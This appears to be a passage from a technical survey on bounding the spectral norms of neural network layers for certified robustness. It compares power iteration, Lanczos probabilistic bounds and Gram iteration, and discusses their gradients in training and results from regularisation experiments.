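For a layer, M is WᵀW, which has no negative eigenvalues, so the difference is at most σ1². With width 1,000, 100 steps and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 126.5 × e^(−20.1), or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. This bounds the probability that the Lanczos estimate of the norm, multiplied by 1/√0.99 (about 1.0051), is still below the true norm. Running the method from two random vectors together lowers the bound to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tropp's theorem assumes exact arithmetic.

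The two formulas give these safety factors for a layer of width 1,000:

| Steps | Power iteration, 1% failure | Power iteration, one in a million | Lanczos, 1% failure | Lanczos, one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.04 | 4.71 | 1.96 | 4.71 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 1.52 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.0012 | 1.0044 |

Tropp's formula is too weak to give a factor for five Lanczos steps at a failure probability of one in a million. The power-iteration factor is still valid in this case, because the Lanczos estimate is at least as high as the power-iteration estimate.

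Multiplying every estimate by a fixed factor such as 1.05 does not guarantee an upper bound. In the earlier example with singular values 1 and 0.7, this factor raises the five-step estimate only from 0.739 to 0.776, still below the true norm of 1. The table shows that the right factor depends on the number of steps and the failure probability, and the formulas show that it also depends on the width. No factor works for every starting vector, since the vector's component along the top direction could be zero.

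These bounds can be computed without knowing the gap between σ1 and σ2. Finding the top direction is harder. *Estimating an Eigenvector by the Power Method with a Random Start* (Del Corso, 1997) proves that any sharp error bound for the direction must depend on the ratio between the two largest eigenvalues.

### Bounds that use the run itself

The factors in the table have to hold for the worst possible matrix. *Probabilistic Upper Bounds for the Matrix Two-Norm* (Hochstenbach, 2013) uses the numbers that the Lanczos method computes to get bounds that adapt to the given matrix.

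After k steps, the method has produced a unit vector q(WᵀW)v, where v is the starting vector and q is a polynomial whose coefficients come from the run. The component of this vector along the top direction is c1 · q(σ1²), where c1 is the component of v along that direction. This product cannot exceed 1 in absolute value. The polynomial rises steeply above the square of the current estimate, so if σ1 were far above the estimate, q(σ1²) would be enormous and c1 would have to be tiny to keep the product within that limit.

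With 1,000 inputs, |c1| is below about 1/2,520 with probability 1%. The solution t of q(t²) = 2,520 that lies above the estimate is therefore an upper bound with probability 99%.

For the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 2, …, 100, ten Lanczos steps gave a guaranteed lower bound of 99.86 and an upper bound of 105.35 that holds with 99% probability. On a 1,000×1,000 matrix from a public test collection, the upper bound after 20 steps was 0.0066 above the true norm, while 20 steps of power iteration gave an estimate 0.035 below it. The extra calculation takes little time compared with the Lanczos steps. Hochstenbach's derivation, like Tropp's, assumes exact arithmetic.

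### What a probabilistic bound permits one to claim

A certified radius computed from such bounds is valid if every layer's bound holds. By the union bound, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of the layers' failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. For 20 layers of width 1,000, each with 100 Lanczos steps and the factor 1.0051, this sum is at most about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The 20 factors multiply to about 1.107, so the certified radius of 0.424 from the earlier example would shrink to 0.383.

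The claim is then that, with probability at least 0.999995 over the draw of the starting vectors, every certificate computed from these norms is valid in real arithmetic. This does not mean that about five certificates in a million are false, because all of a network's certificates use the same norms. One unlucky draw could make many of them false at once, and certifying more inputs with the same norms does not change the risk.

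Repeating the calculation can raise the failure probability. A developer might run the procedure 50 times with different random vectors and report the lowest upper bound. That bound is wrong if any of the 50 is wrong, so its failure probability can be up to 50 times that of a single run. Reporting the highest bound instead does not raise the failure probability. A developer who certifies several networks can add their failure probabilities to get an upper limit on the chance that at least one certificate is wrong.

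All of these probabilities assume that the starting vector is random and independent of the weights. Training code often breaks this assumption by keeping the vector from one update to the next, as the method of Leino and colleagues does. The kept vector depends on the weights. It may well give a better estimate than a fresh one, but the theorems' failure probabilities no longer apply. Independence is also in doubt when the same random seed is used for both the initial weights and the starting vector.

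The bound gives no guarantee if an attacker can choose the weights after seeing the starting vector. In 100 Lanczos steps, the method explores a space of at most 101 dimensions. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the attacker can therefore choose a unit input vector w perpendicular to that whole space, and a unit output vector u perpendicular to everything W maps it to. Adding c·uwᵀ to W, for any positive number c, changes none of the products that the method computes, so the estimate and its upper bound stay the same. But if the sign of u is chosen suitably, the new matrix lengthens w by a factor of at least c.

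To rule this out, whoever relies on the certificate can draw the starting vectors personally, after the weights are final.

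## Gram iteration as a differentiable upper bound

Delattre and colleagues proposed Gram iteration in 2023 as an alternative to power iteration. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's matrix, while Gram iteration starts with that matrix and, at each step, multiplies the current matrix by its own transpose. In exact arithmetic, the resulting estimate is never below the spectral norm, however early the iteration stops. Because the method has no starting vector, there is no risk of an unlucky random draw, and an attacker can't choose weights to exploit a vector that is already fixed.

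### Why every iterate is an upper bound

For a matrix G, the procedure with k products is:

1. Replace G by GᵀG, and do this k times.
2. Compute the Frobenius norm of the final matrix.
3. Take the square root k times.

For complex matrices, which arise with convolutions, the conjugate transpose G* takes the place of Gᵀ.

GᵀG scales the i-th right singular vector of G by σi², so its singular values are the squares of those of G. After k iterations, the largest singular value is σ1 raised to the power 2ᵏ. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is never smaller than its largest singular value, so taking the square root of the final matrix's Frobenius norm k times gives an upper bound on σ1. This holds for every k, including k = 0, where the bound is the Frobenius norm of G.

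The result also has a closed form. Let p = 2ᵏ⁺¹. The squared Frobenius norm of the final matrix is the sum of the σiᵖ, so the procedure returns

(σ1ᵖ + σ2ᵖ + …)^(1/p).

This is the Schatten norm of order p. For p = 2 it is the Frobenius norm, and as p grows, the largest singular value dominates the sum and the norm tends to σ1. Each product doubles p, which never makes the bound worse. If we rescale G so that its Schatten norm of order p is 1, every singular value is at most 1. Squaring the terms σiᵖ then cannot increase any of them, so the norm of order 2p is also at most 1.

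The sum of the σᵢᵖ equals the trace of (GᵀG)^(p/2), so it is a polynomial in the entries of G. It is positive unless G is zero, so the bound has a gradient at every nonzero matrix, including those whose two largest singular values are equal, where the spectral norm itself has no gradient.

### How far above the norm the bound can be

If G has rank r, it has r nonzero singular values, and none of them exceeds σ1. The sum is therefore at most rσ1ᵖ, which gives

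σ1 ≤ bound ≤ r^(1/p) · σ1.

The rank is at most the smaller dimension of the matrix, so one can calculate the largest possible excess in advance. The worst case occurs when all the nonzero singular values are equal.

Delattre and colleagues number the original matrix t = 1, so computing the t-th matrix takes t − 1 products, and p = 2ᵗ. The table shows the bound for the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.99, whose spectral norm is 1, and the worst-case factor for matrices of rank 1,000.

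| t | Products | Order p | Bound for the example matrix | Worst-case factor, rank 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.407 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.183 | 5.62 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 1.085 | 2.37 |
| 5 | 4 | 32 | 1.017 | 1.24 |
| 7 | 6 | 128 | 1.0019 | 1.055 |
| 9 | 8 | 512 | 1.00001 | 1.014 |
| 10 | 9 | 1,024 | 1.00000003 | 1.0068 |

At first, the excess for the example matrix roughly halves with each product, because 0.99ᵖ is still close to 1 and both singular values contribute almost equally. Once 0.99ᵖ is small, the excess falls much faster, by a factor of about 340 from t = 9 to t = 10.

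Near-equal singular values made power iteration appear to have converged when its estimate was still 1% too low. They also slow Gram iteration, but the rank formula limits how far its bound can exceed the norm. Unlike power iteration, Gram iteration therefore gives an interval that must contain the norm. For the example matrix at t = 5, the upper bound is 1.0172, and dividing it by 2^(1/32) gives a lower bound of 0.9954.

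One more matrix-vector product gives a better lower bound. As the iteration proceeds, the matrix approaches a multiple of vvᵀ, where v is the top input direction, and Delattre and colleagues point out that its columns then become multiples of v. If a column is rescaled to length 1 and multiplied by the original matrix, the length of the result is a lower bound, as it is for any unit vector. They allow any nonzero column, but after finitely many steps the choice affects the bound. In the example, the longest column gives 1, while the second column, which is nonzero and points along the second axis, gives 0.99.

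The worst-case factors multiply across layers. For 20 layers of rank 1,000, the product of the bounds at t = 10 can be up to 14% too high, which would shrink the certified radius of 0.424 from the earlier example to 0.371. At t = 13, the product is at most 1.7% too high and the radius is at least 0.417. Both radii are valid. Tobler and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons. The share of test images they could certify rose with the number of matrix products and levelled off at 95.74% after 11. With 11 products, the bound for a layer of that width is at most 0.12% too high.

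### Counting products and roots

In the theorem, the original matrix has index t = 1, but the pseudocode in the same paper counts products, so ten iterations of the program correspond to t = 11 in the theorem. Tobler and colleagues and Murray number the original matrix 0, so their index equals the number of products.

A safe rule is to take one square root for each product. An extra root can turn the upper bound into an underestimate when the norm is above 1. For example, a program would report about 2 for a layer of norm 4. A missing root can do the same when the norm is below 1, giving about 0.25 for a layer of norm 0.5.

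### Rescaling against overflow

Repeated squaring soon overflows 32-bit floating point, whose largest number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A 1,000×1,000 matrix of standard normal entries has a spectral norm of about 63, and after five squarings the norm is 63³², or about 4 × 10⁵⁷.

Small norms are more dangerous than large ones because the error they cause is harder to notice. If a layer has norm 0.5, the matrix after eight products has norm 0.5²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic every entry then rounds to zero, and the program returns a bound of zero, which looks like an ordinary result. An overflow would show up as infinity or an error value.

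Delattre and colleagues avoid both problems by dividing the matrix by its Frobenius norm before each product. Dividing by c before a product divides the result by c², and each later product squares that factor again. The program keeps the logarithm of the combined factor in a running total r, which starts at zero and becomes 2(r + log c) at each step. After N products, it takes the N square roots and multiplies the result by exp(r/2ᴺ).

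For one product on the example matrix, c is 1.40716. The rescaled matrix has entries 0.71065 and 0.70354, and its Gram matrix has entries 0.50503 and 0.49497. The Gram matrix has Frobenius norm 0.70714, whose square root is 0.84092. Multiplying by 1.40716 restores the scale and gives 1.183, as in the table.

Without the last multiplication, the program would have returned 0.841, which is below the true norm. The error is worse for layers with large norms. Just before the final product, the rescaled matrix has Frobenius norm 1, so the Frobenius norm of its Gram matrix lies between 1/√r and 1, where r is now the rank. After ten products and ten roots, a program that skips the unscaling returns a number between 0.9966 and 1 for every nonzero matrix of rank up to 1,000. It would return almost the same value for a layer with norm 100 as for one with norm 0.01. A developer who expects norms near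 1 because training pushed them there could easily mistake these values for correct estimates.

The divisor can be any positive number, not just the exact Frobenius norm, as long as the program uses that same number to undo the division. This holds up to rounding errors, which a certifier has to track separately.

### Other norms, and how fast the bound converges

Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, replaced the final Frobenius norm with other matrix norms. Their upper bound requires a consistent norm, meaning that ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖‖B‖ for all A and B. One example is the largest row sum of absolute values, which they use for zero-padded convolutions because it is easy to compute from the kernel.

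After at least one product, the current matrix B is symmetric, and its largest singular value λ is an eigenvalue with some eigenvector v. Let V be a square matrix with v in every column. Then BV = λV, so any consistent norm satisfies λ‖V‖ = ‖BV‖ ≤ ‖B‖‖V‖, and therefore λ ≤ ‖B‖.

Gram iteration needs a consistent norm to guarantee an upper bound. The largest absolute entry of a matrix is a norm, but not a consistent one. For the 2×2 matrix of ones, which has spectral norm 2, using this norm gives estimates of 1, 1.41, 1.68 and 1.83 for t = 1 to 4. These estimates converge to 2 from below.

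The bound also depends on the symmetry. The 2024 theorem states it for every t ≥ 1, but it can fail at t = 1, where the matrix is the original one. For example, a matrix with two rows equal to (1, 0) has a largest row sum of 1 but a spectral norm of √2. *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning*, Delattre's 2025 doctoral thesis, states the result only for t ≥ 2, where it holds.

The thesis also corrects the rate of convergence. Delattre and colleagues (2024) claimed that convergence is quadratic for any matrix norm, meaning that the error is bounded by a sequence that converges quadratically to zero. Their proof expands the square of a small error incorrectly, which makes a ratio appear to settle at 1/6 when it actually grows like 2ᵗ. According to the thesis, the error is only guaranteed in general to be at most a constant times 2⁻ᵗ, so each product may do no more than halve it.

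The projection onto the direction (0.8, 0.6) shows the difference. Its matrix has rows (0.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36) and spectral norm 1. Its Frobenius norm is also 1, so the Frobenius bound is exact before any iteration. Its largest row sum is 1.12. Because the matrix equals its own Gram matrix, iterating leaves it unchanged, and the row-sum bound falls only gradually, through successive square roots, to 1.058, 1.029 and 1.014.

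With the Frobenius norm, and a gap between σ1 and σ2, convergence is much faster. Let ρ = σ2/σ1, and suppose that the remaining singular values are smaller still. For large t the relative excess is approximately

ρ^(2ᵗ) / 2ᵗ.

One more product therefore squares the excess and multiplies it by 2ᵗ⁻¹. Quadratic convergence requires a bounded multiplier, but this one grows with t. The squaring soon outweighs that growth, so the 2023 paper accurately describes the convergence as almost quadratic. If σ1 and σ2 are equal, each product only halves the excess, as in the worst case above.

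Delattre credits Friedland's 1991 analysis of repeated matrix squaring with an earlier version of the convergence result, for square matrices and presented without an implementation or experiments.

### The comparison with power iteration

Delattre and colleagues compared Gram iteration with power iteration on 100 random 2,000×1,000 matrices with normally distributed entries, using the largest singular value from a full singular value decomposition as the reference. Gram iteration matched the reference to numerical precision in fewer than 15 iterations on every matrix. Power iteration needed at least 90 iterations, usually far more, and up to 5,000 in some runs. Its average error was negative at every iteration count, as expected of a method proven to give a lower bound.

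| Method | Iterations | Relative error | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | 10 | −3.3 × 10⁻² | 0.08 billion |
| Power iteration | 100 | −1.4 × 10⁻³ | 0.8 billion |
| Power iteration | 1,000 | −2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 billion |
| Gram iteration | 10 | +6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 22 billion |
| Gram iteration | 11 | +4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 24 billion |
| Gram iteration | 12 | +4.3 × 10⁻¹² | 26 billion |

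The errors come from the paper, and the operation counts follow from the matrix sizes. The last three errors closely fit the formula for the excess. Ten iterations correspond to t = 11, so the next error should be (6.75 × 10⁻⁶)² × 2¹⁰, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

Comparing iteration counts makes Gram iteration look more efficient than it is, because each Gram iteration multiplies two matrices, while a power step multiplies a matrix by a vector twice. Ten Gram iterations take as much arithmetic as 2,750 power steps. Power iteration needed less arithmetic to reach an error of a few millionths on these matrices. Gram iteration needs less only at higher accuracy, though it also benefits from graphics processors, which run large matrix products very efficiently.

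It is harder to tell how much time this saves. The paper reports 1.83 milliseconds for ten Gram iterations and 104 milliseconds for 1,000 power steps. But it also reports 4 milliseconds for ten iterations on a 50,000×50,000 matrix, which would require about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, thousands of times more than a single graphics processor can deliver. Graphics processors run queued instructions in the background, so the timer probably stopped before the work was finished, though this would not affect the accuracy figures.

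Random normal matrices are also a fairly mild test for both methods. Their singular values are spread out, and a random starting vector is unlikely to be nearly perpendicular to the top singular vector of a matrix chosen independently of it. Gram iteration overestimates the spectral norm by a factor of at most r^(1/p) even for trained or maliciously chosen weights, which experiments on random matrices could not establish.

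### What it costs

A product of two n×n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, so nine products take about 18n³. Tobler and colleagues save almost half of this by computing only one triangle of each Gram matrix, since the other triangle mirrors it. Rump's check of a candidate bound by Cholesky factorisation still takes fewer operations, about 14n³/3. This makes it a strong alternative for a single bound after training, but it gives no gradient.

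When G is not square, GGᵀ and GᵀG differ in size but have the same nonzero singular values, so a program can start with the smaller one. Murray certifies a CIFAR-10 network whose first layer has 3,072 inputs and 512 outputs. For this layer, using the 512×512 matrix instead of the 3,072×3,072 one reduces the arithmetic in every later product by a factor of 216, and on a laptop it cut the computation from minutes to seconds.

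The choice also affects memory, since that layer has about 1.6 million weights but the larger Gram matrix has 9.4 million entries. If a layer is sparse, the first product can be dense, as it is in the Cholesky check.

More fundamentally, Gram iteration needs the matrix itself, whereas power iteration and the Lanczos method only need a routine that multiplies vectors by it. This rules out the plain procedure for convolutions, which need versions that exploit the structure of their matrices. A 3×3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels stores only 36,864 weights, but on a 56×56 image it acts as a matrix with about 40 billion entries, which would take up 160 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers.

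Training takes additional memory, because standard automatic differentiation keeps the intermediate matrices until it has computed the gradient. For the convolutional layers of ResNet18, with six iterations, Delattre and colleagues measured 9.8 gigabytes of memory with automatic differentiation and 4.3 with an explicit formula for the gradient.

### Variants outside robustness

In 2025 and 2026 the same bound appeared in work on Newton–Schulz iteration, which some optimisers use to set all nonzero singular values of a matrix to 1 while keeping its singular vectors. Newton–Schulz uses only matrix products, but its classical form converges only if the starting matrix has a spectral norm below √3. Programs therefore first divide the matrix by an upper bound on its norm. The usual choice is the Frobenius norm, which is safe but can shrink the small singular values so much that convergence slows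 down.

*Accelerating Newton-Schulz Iteration for Orthogonalization via Chebyshev-type Polynomials* (2025) suggests dividing by the k-th power version instead,

‖(AᵀA)ᵏ‖_F^(1/(2k)),

where the subscript F marks the Frobenius norm. This is the Schatten norm of order 4k. For k = 1 and k = 2 it equals the bound after one and two Gram products, and for k = 3, which is order 12, it lies between the bounds after two and three. Newton–Schulz computes these powers of AᵀA anyway, so the better bound requires no additional matrix products.

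*Cost-free Spectral Estimation for Adaptive Newton--Schulz in Matrix Optimizers* (2026) uses order 8 and finds the bound nearly tight for every type of matrix tested, unlike the Frobenius norm. The worst-case factor at order 8 is 2.37 for rank 1,000, so the matrices tested must have had only a few singular values close to the largest. A certifier could not assume this about a layer, particularly if training pushes many of its singular values towards 1.

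*Fast Differentiable SVD on GPU via Polar Decomposition* (2026) skips even the first Gram product and divides the matrix by √(RC), the earlier bound from row and column sums, on the grounds that computing the spectral norm takes too much computation. A loose bound only adds some iterations to Newton–Schulz. In a robustness certificate, however, each layer's bound shrinks the certified radius by the factor by which it overestimates the norm, and these factors multiply across layers, so the additional Gram products are usually worth computing.

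## Gradients of the estimate during training

A developer who wants large certified radii usually adds a penalty on the layers' spectral norms to the training loss. Training then requires the gradient of the norm, a matrix whose entries give the rate at which the norm rises as each weight increases. Each update subtracts a small multiple of this matrix from the weights. The exact norm and its estimates from power iteration and Gram iteration have different gradients, and the differences are large when the top singular values are close together.

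### The outer product of the top singular vectors

The spectral norm is the largest value of uᵀWv over all unit vectors u and v, and the top singular vectors u1 and v1 attain it. Suppose W changes to W + tE, for some matrix E and a small number t. Keeping the same two vectors gives a lower bound on the new norm:

σ1(W + tE) ≥ u1ᵀ(W + tE)v1 = σ1(W) + t · u1ᵀEv1.

The two sides are equal at t = 0, and the left side is at least as large for both positive and negative t. If the left side has a slope at t = 0, that slope must therefore equal u1ᵀEv1. It does have one whenever σ1 > σ2, so the gradient is the outer product

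∇σ1 = u1v1ᵀ,

whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of u1 times the j-th entry of v1.

The spectral norm of the example matrix diag(1, 0.99) has the gradient diag(1, 0). Subtracting 0.005 times this gradient from the matrix lowers the norm to 0.995 and leaves the other singular value at 0.99. In *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, Yoshida and Miyato (2017) penalise half the squared spectral norm of each layer, which has the gradient σ1u1v1ᵀ. They prefer this to weight decay, which penalises the squared Frobenius norm, because weight decay shrinks a matrix in all directions and may discard information about the input.

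A gradient step on the spectral norm reduces only the largest singular value, which becomes a drawback once σ1 has fallen close to σ2. At diag(1, 0.99), for example, the gradient is diag(1, 0). Subtracting 0.02 times this gradient gives diag(0.98, 0.99), so the norm falls by only 0.01. The next gradient is diag(0, 1), and later steps continue to alternate between the two singular values.

### Ties, and backpropagation through an SVD

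If the top singular values are exactly equal, the outer product is not unique. For diag(1, 1), every unit vector v is a top singular vector with u = v, so every such vvᵀ is a candidate gradient, including diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1). The norm has no gradient at this matrix, because raising the first diagonal entry raises the norm, but lowering that entry doesn't change it.

The spectral norm is convex, so a subgradient can replace the gradient. Luo and colleagues define a matrix Z as a subgradient at W if σ1(W) + ⟨Z, Y − W⟩ is at most σ1(Y) for every matrix Y, where ⟨·,·⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. All the candidates vvᵀ are subgradients, and so are their weighted averages, but some are more useful than others. Subtracting a small multiple of diag(1, 0) from diag(1, 1) leaves the norm at 1, while subtracting a small multiple of diag(½, ½) lowers it.

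Yoshida and Miyato assume that the two largest singular values are never equal in practice because numerical errors keep them apart. This is reasonable for exact ties, but a penalty on the largest singular value pushes it towards the second largest, so the two are often nearly equal. The gradient then jumps from one direction to another between updates.

Near-ties are a more serious problem for a loss that depends on the singular vectors. Adding 0.001 to both off-diagonal entries of the example matrix raises its norm by only 0.0001 but rotates its top singular vector by 5.7 degrees. If the second singular value were 0.999, the vector would rotate by 32 degrees. *Robust Differentiable SVD* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2021) gives the gradient for the eigenvalues λi and eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix. Only the terms that come from the eigenvectors contain the factor 1/(λi − λj), which grows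 without limit as two eigenvalues approach each other.

Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network that decorrelates its features, an operation that uses all the eigenvectors. When they backpropagated through a standard singular value decomposition (SVD), training failed more than half the time with 4×4 matrices and every time with larger ones.

A penalty on the spectral norm needs only the largest singular value, σ1. PyTorch's documentation for *torch.linalg.svd* warns about gradients through the singular vectors but describes the gradients of the singular values alone as always numerically stable. Delattre and colleagues' conclusion that the ill-conditioned backward pass makes SVD difficult to use for regularisation is therefore too strong for this penalty.

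A developer can still run into the problem by computing u1ᵀWv1 with u1 and v1 from a differentiable SVD. The gradient contributions through u1 and v1 should be zero, but the program computes them by dividing by σ1² − σ2². This magnifies rounding errors when σ1 and σ2 are nearly equal, and gives zero divided by zero when they are equal. Requesting only the singular values from the library avoids this. Running time is a stronger objection to using a full SVD during training.

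### Two ways to differentiate power iteration

Let v be the final unit vector of power iteration, s = ‖Wv‖ the estimate, and u = Wv/s. If W changes by a small dW, then v changes too, by some dv, because the iteration that produced it used W. The estimate changes by

ds = uᵀ(dW)v + uᵀW(dv).

Treating the vectors as constants keeps only the first term, which gives the gradient uvᵀ. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.utils.parametrizations* does this by turning off gradient tracking during the power steps and then computing the dot product of u and Wv. *FragileFlow* (2026), a training method for making foundation models more robust, holds v fixed between periodic refreshes and uses the gradient Wvvᵀ/s, which equals uvᵀ because Wv/s is u.

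Backpropagating through every step instead includes the second term. *Backpropagation-Friendly Eigendecomposition* (2019) gives the formula for symmetric matrices as a sum with one term per step. Standard automatic differentiation must store every intermediate vector to compute this sum. *Text Information Aggregation with Centrality Attention* (2020) proves that the early steps receive a negligible share of the gradient once the iteration has run long enough, so it suggests iterating to convergence without storing the intermediate vectors and then running some extra steps to obtain the gradient.

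The fixed-vector gradient omits the dependence of u and v on the weights, so Delattre and colleagues call it incomplete. The omitted term, uᵀW(dv), is zero once the vectors have converged, because Wᵀu then equals σ1v, and dv is perpendicular to v since v always has length 1. Before convergence, the omitted term is the dot product of dv with the part of Wᵀu perpendicular to v, which is the residual WᵀWv − s²v divided by s.

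For the example matrix and the starting vector (0.01, 0.99995), both gradients follow from the closed formula for the estimate. The table gives their diagonal entries, which are the rates at which the estimate changes with the singular values 1 and 0.99.

| Power steps | Vectors held fixed | Backpropagation through every step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00015 and 0.9998 | 0.00021 and 0.9998 |
| 230 | 0.51 and 0.49 | 2.81 and −1.83 |
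| 447 | 0.9998 and 0.0002 | 1.003 and −0.003 |

After 10 steps, both gradients point almost entirely in the direction that changes the smaller singular value. The complete gradient does not help because, although it is the correct gradient of the estimate, the estimate itself is inaccurate. A small gradient descent step using either gradient lowers the estimate but has almost no effect on the norm.

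At 230 steps, the complete gradient is a worse guide than the fixed-vector gradient. Its second entry is negative because raising the smaller singular value slows the iteration's convergence to the top direction, which lowers the estimate. An optimiser using this gradient to reduce the estimate would therefore do so partly by raising the smaller singular value. The fixed-vector gradient has no negative entry here, and its Frobenius norm is always 1.

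Delattre and colleagues cite *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) for the point about incompleteness, but in its introduction Singla and Feizi raise a different objection, to Ryu and colleagues' version of power iteration for convolutions. The matrix of a convolution has many entries that are always zero and many copies of each kernel weight. The outer product assigns nonzero gradients to the zeros and different gradients to the copies. This problem is easy to solve, because the gradient for a kernel weight is the sum of the outer-product entries at all the positions where that weight appears. Backpropagating through the convolution with u and v held fixed computes this sum automatically.

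With spectral normalisation, which divides the weights by the estimated norm, training can even drop the gradient through the norm altogether. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this caused no loss of performance on a subset of Atari games. A penalty on the norm needs this gradient because it affects the weights only through it.

### The gradient of the Gram bound

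The Gram bound with index t is f = S^(1/p), where p = 2ᵗ and S is the trace of (GᵀG)^(p/2). When G changes by dG, the chain rule for traces gives

dS = p · ⟨G(GᵀG)^(p/2−1), dG⟩.

Differentiating S^(1/p) multiplies this by S^(1/p−1)/p. Since S = fᵖ, the result is

∇f = G(GᵀG)^(p/2−1) / f^(p−1) = Σ (σi/f)^(p−1) uiviᵀ.

The first form is the explicit gradient that Delattre and colleagues derive, in different notation. The second shows how this gradient relates to the gradient of the exact norm. Every singular direction contributes an outer product, with a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with its singular value. The formula never divides by a difference between singular values, so nearly equal singular values cause no problems.

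At t = 5, p = 32 and the estimate for the example matrix is f = 1.0172. The weights are 1/1.0172³¹ and (0.99/1.0172)³¹, so the gradient is about diag(0.59, 0.43).

| Method | Weight on singular value 1 | Weight on singular value 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm (t = 1) | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Gram iteration, t = 5 | 0.590 | 0.432 |
| Gram iteration, t = 7 | 0.785 | 0.219 |
| Gram iteration, t = 10 | 1.000 | 0.00003 |
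| Power iteration, converged | 1 | 0 |

With few products, the penalty acts much like weight decay. With more, it lowers all the singular values near the top together, which avoids the alternation described above, and with many it acts on the top direction alone. At an exact tie such as diag(1, 1), the gradient for t = 5 is about diag(0.51, 0.51), close to the subgradient diag(½, ½) that lowers both values.

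The powers of GᵀG can overflow, so Delattre and colleagues divide G by its spectral norm σ1 before evaluating the formula, then multiply the result by 1/σ1 to undo the rescaling. The formula as written doesn't need the second step, because doubling G doubles f and leaves the gradient unchanged. For a layer with norm 10, the extra factor would make the penalty's gradient ten times too small, although its direction would still be right.

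### Regularising a ResNet18

Delattre and colleagues compared several penalties by training a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They set a target norm of 1 for every convolutional layer and added 0.1 times a layer's estimated norm to the loss only when that estimate exceeded 1. After training, they measured the norms with an exact method for circular padding.

With six Gram products, every layer finished at the target. The matrices used in Gram iteration have rank at most 512, so the bound can be at most 5% too high. A layer whose bound is exactly 1 therefore has a norm between 0.95 and 1.

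With Singla and Feizi's bound, the layers' norms scattered around the target and reached 1.1. This bound is a constant times the smallest of four matrix norms, and if computed exactly it is never below the layer's norm. But the program computed the four matrix norms with ten steps of power iteration. The experiment doesn't show whether a final norm of 1.1 arose because these steps underestimated the bound by more than its slack or because the penalty was too weak to hold that layer's norm down.

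A closed formula by Araujo and colleagues instead overestimates the norms, so the penalty constrained some layers too tightly. For one layer of a pretrained ResNet18, the formula gives 57.33, while the exact norm is 7.48. If that ratio persisted during training, holding the formula's value at 1 would hold the layer's norm near 0.13.

The accuracies below are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations.

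| Penalty | Test accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.32 ± 0.12% | 11.4 |
| Weight decay | 93.30 ± 0.19% | 11.4 |
| Ryu and colleagues (power iteration on the convolution) | 93.27 ± 0.13% | 95.0 |
| Araujo and colleagues | 90.66 ± 0.26% | 37.4 |
| Singla and Feizi | 93.29 ± 0.15% | 38.4 |
| Gram iteration | 93.48 ± 0.08% | 31.9 |
| Exact SVD | not finished | about 6,750 |

At 6,750 seconds per epoch, the SVD run would have taken more than 15 days. Gram iteration was the fastest spectral penalty, but it still made training 2.8 times slower than with no penalty. It raised accuracy by only 0.16 percentage points, or 16 of the 10,000 test images, though the gain is probably not due to chance, given the small spread over ten runs. The loose formula lowered accuracy by 2.7 points.

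On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the Gram penalty increased training time by only about 5%. Accuracy was 70.77% over four runs, compared with 69.76% for a baseline with weight decay.

Singla and Feizi had reported a larger benefit from their own penalty on a ResNet-32 trained without weight decay. The network's CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 91.26% to as much as 92.23%, and all 13 penalty strengths they tried improved it. With weight decay, some strengths raised accuracy and others lowered it. Their baseline was weaker than the ResNet18 baseline, which may explain part of the larger benefit.

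They also trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits with a penalty on its curvature, which they bounded using the layers' spectral norms. The share of test images correctly classified and certified at radius 0.5 rose from 0% to 75.26%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 98.35% to 94.85%.

### Why a low estimate does little harm in training

Training code often runs a single step of power iteration per update. Yoshida and Miyato found one step adequate when it starts from the vector computed in the previous update. With batches of 4,096 images, their penalty gave the best test accuracy in all four of their combinations of network and dataset. With batches of 64, weight decay did slightly better in two of the four.

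Reusing the vector works because the weights move slowly. If an update changes W by a matrix E, the norm rises by at most σ1(E), and the estimate from the old vector falls by at most σ1(E). The shortfall therefore grows by at most 2σ1(E) before the next power step. That step cannot lower the estimate. The ResNet18 training above makes about 39,000 updates, so one step per update gives far more than the few hundred steps the example matrix needed.

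The penalty's errors also tend to correct themselves. Suppose only the penalty changes the example matrix, and each update runs one power step and then subtracts 0.01·uvᵀ. Starting from (0.01, 0.99995), the first updates lower the smaller singular value instead of the larger one, which widens the gap between them and speeds up the power iteration. The vector lies midway between the two axes after about 26 updates, compared with about 230 steps if the weights stay fixed. Over those 26 or so updates, the penalty needlessly lowers the smaller singular value from 0.99 to about 0.74.

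If the estimate stays too low, the penalty is too weak or switches off too early, and the layer ends up with a larger norm than the developer intended. In a 20-layer network with every norm at 1.1 instead of 1, the product bound would be 6.7 times larger and the certified radii 6.7 times smaller. These radii would still be valid if the developer recomputed the norms with a guaranteed upper bound after training.

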